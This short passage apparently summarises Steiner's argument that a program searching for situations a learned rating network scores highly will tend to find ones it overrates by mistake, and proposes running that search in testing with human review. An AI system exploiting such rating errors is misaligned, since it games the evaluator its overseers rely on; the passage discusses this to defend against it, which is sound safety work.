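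A deliberate search can also produce unfamiliar inputs. Steiner imagines a network that rates how good a situation is for people, and a program that looks for situations with high ratings. The more situations the program tries, the more likely it is to find one that the network rates highly by mistake. He expects such mistakes to be especially easy to find when the rating and the uncertainty estimate come from the same output, and thinks every other method is vulnerable too. Testing on ordinary situations reveals little about this risk, so the developer has to run the search during testing and have people examine the situations it finds.
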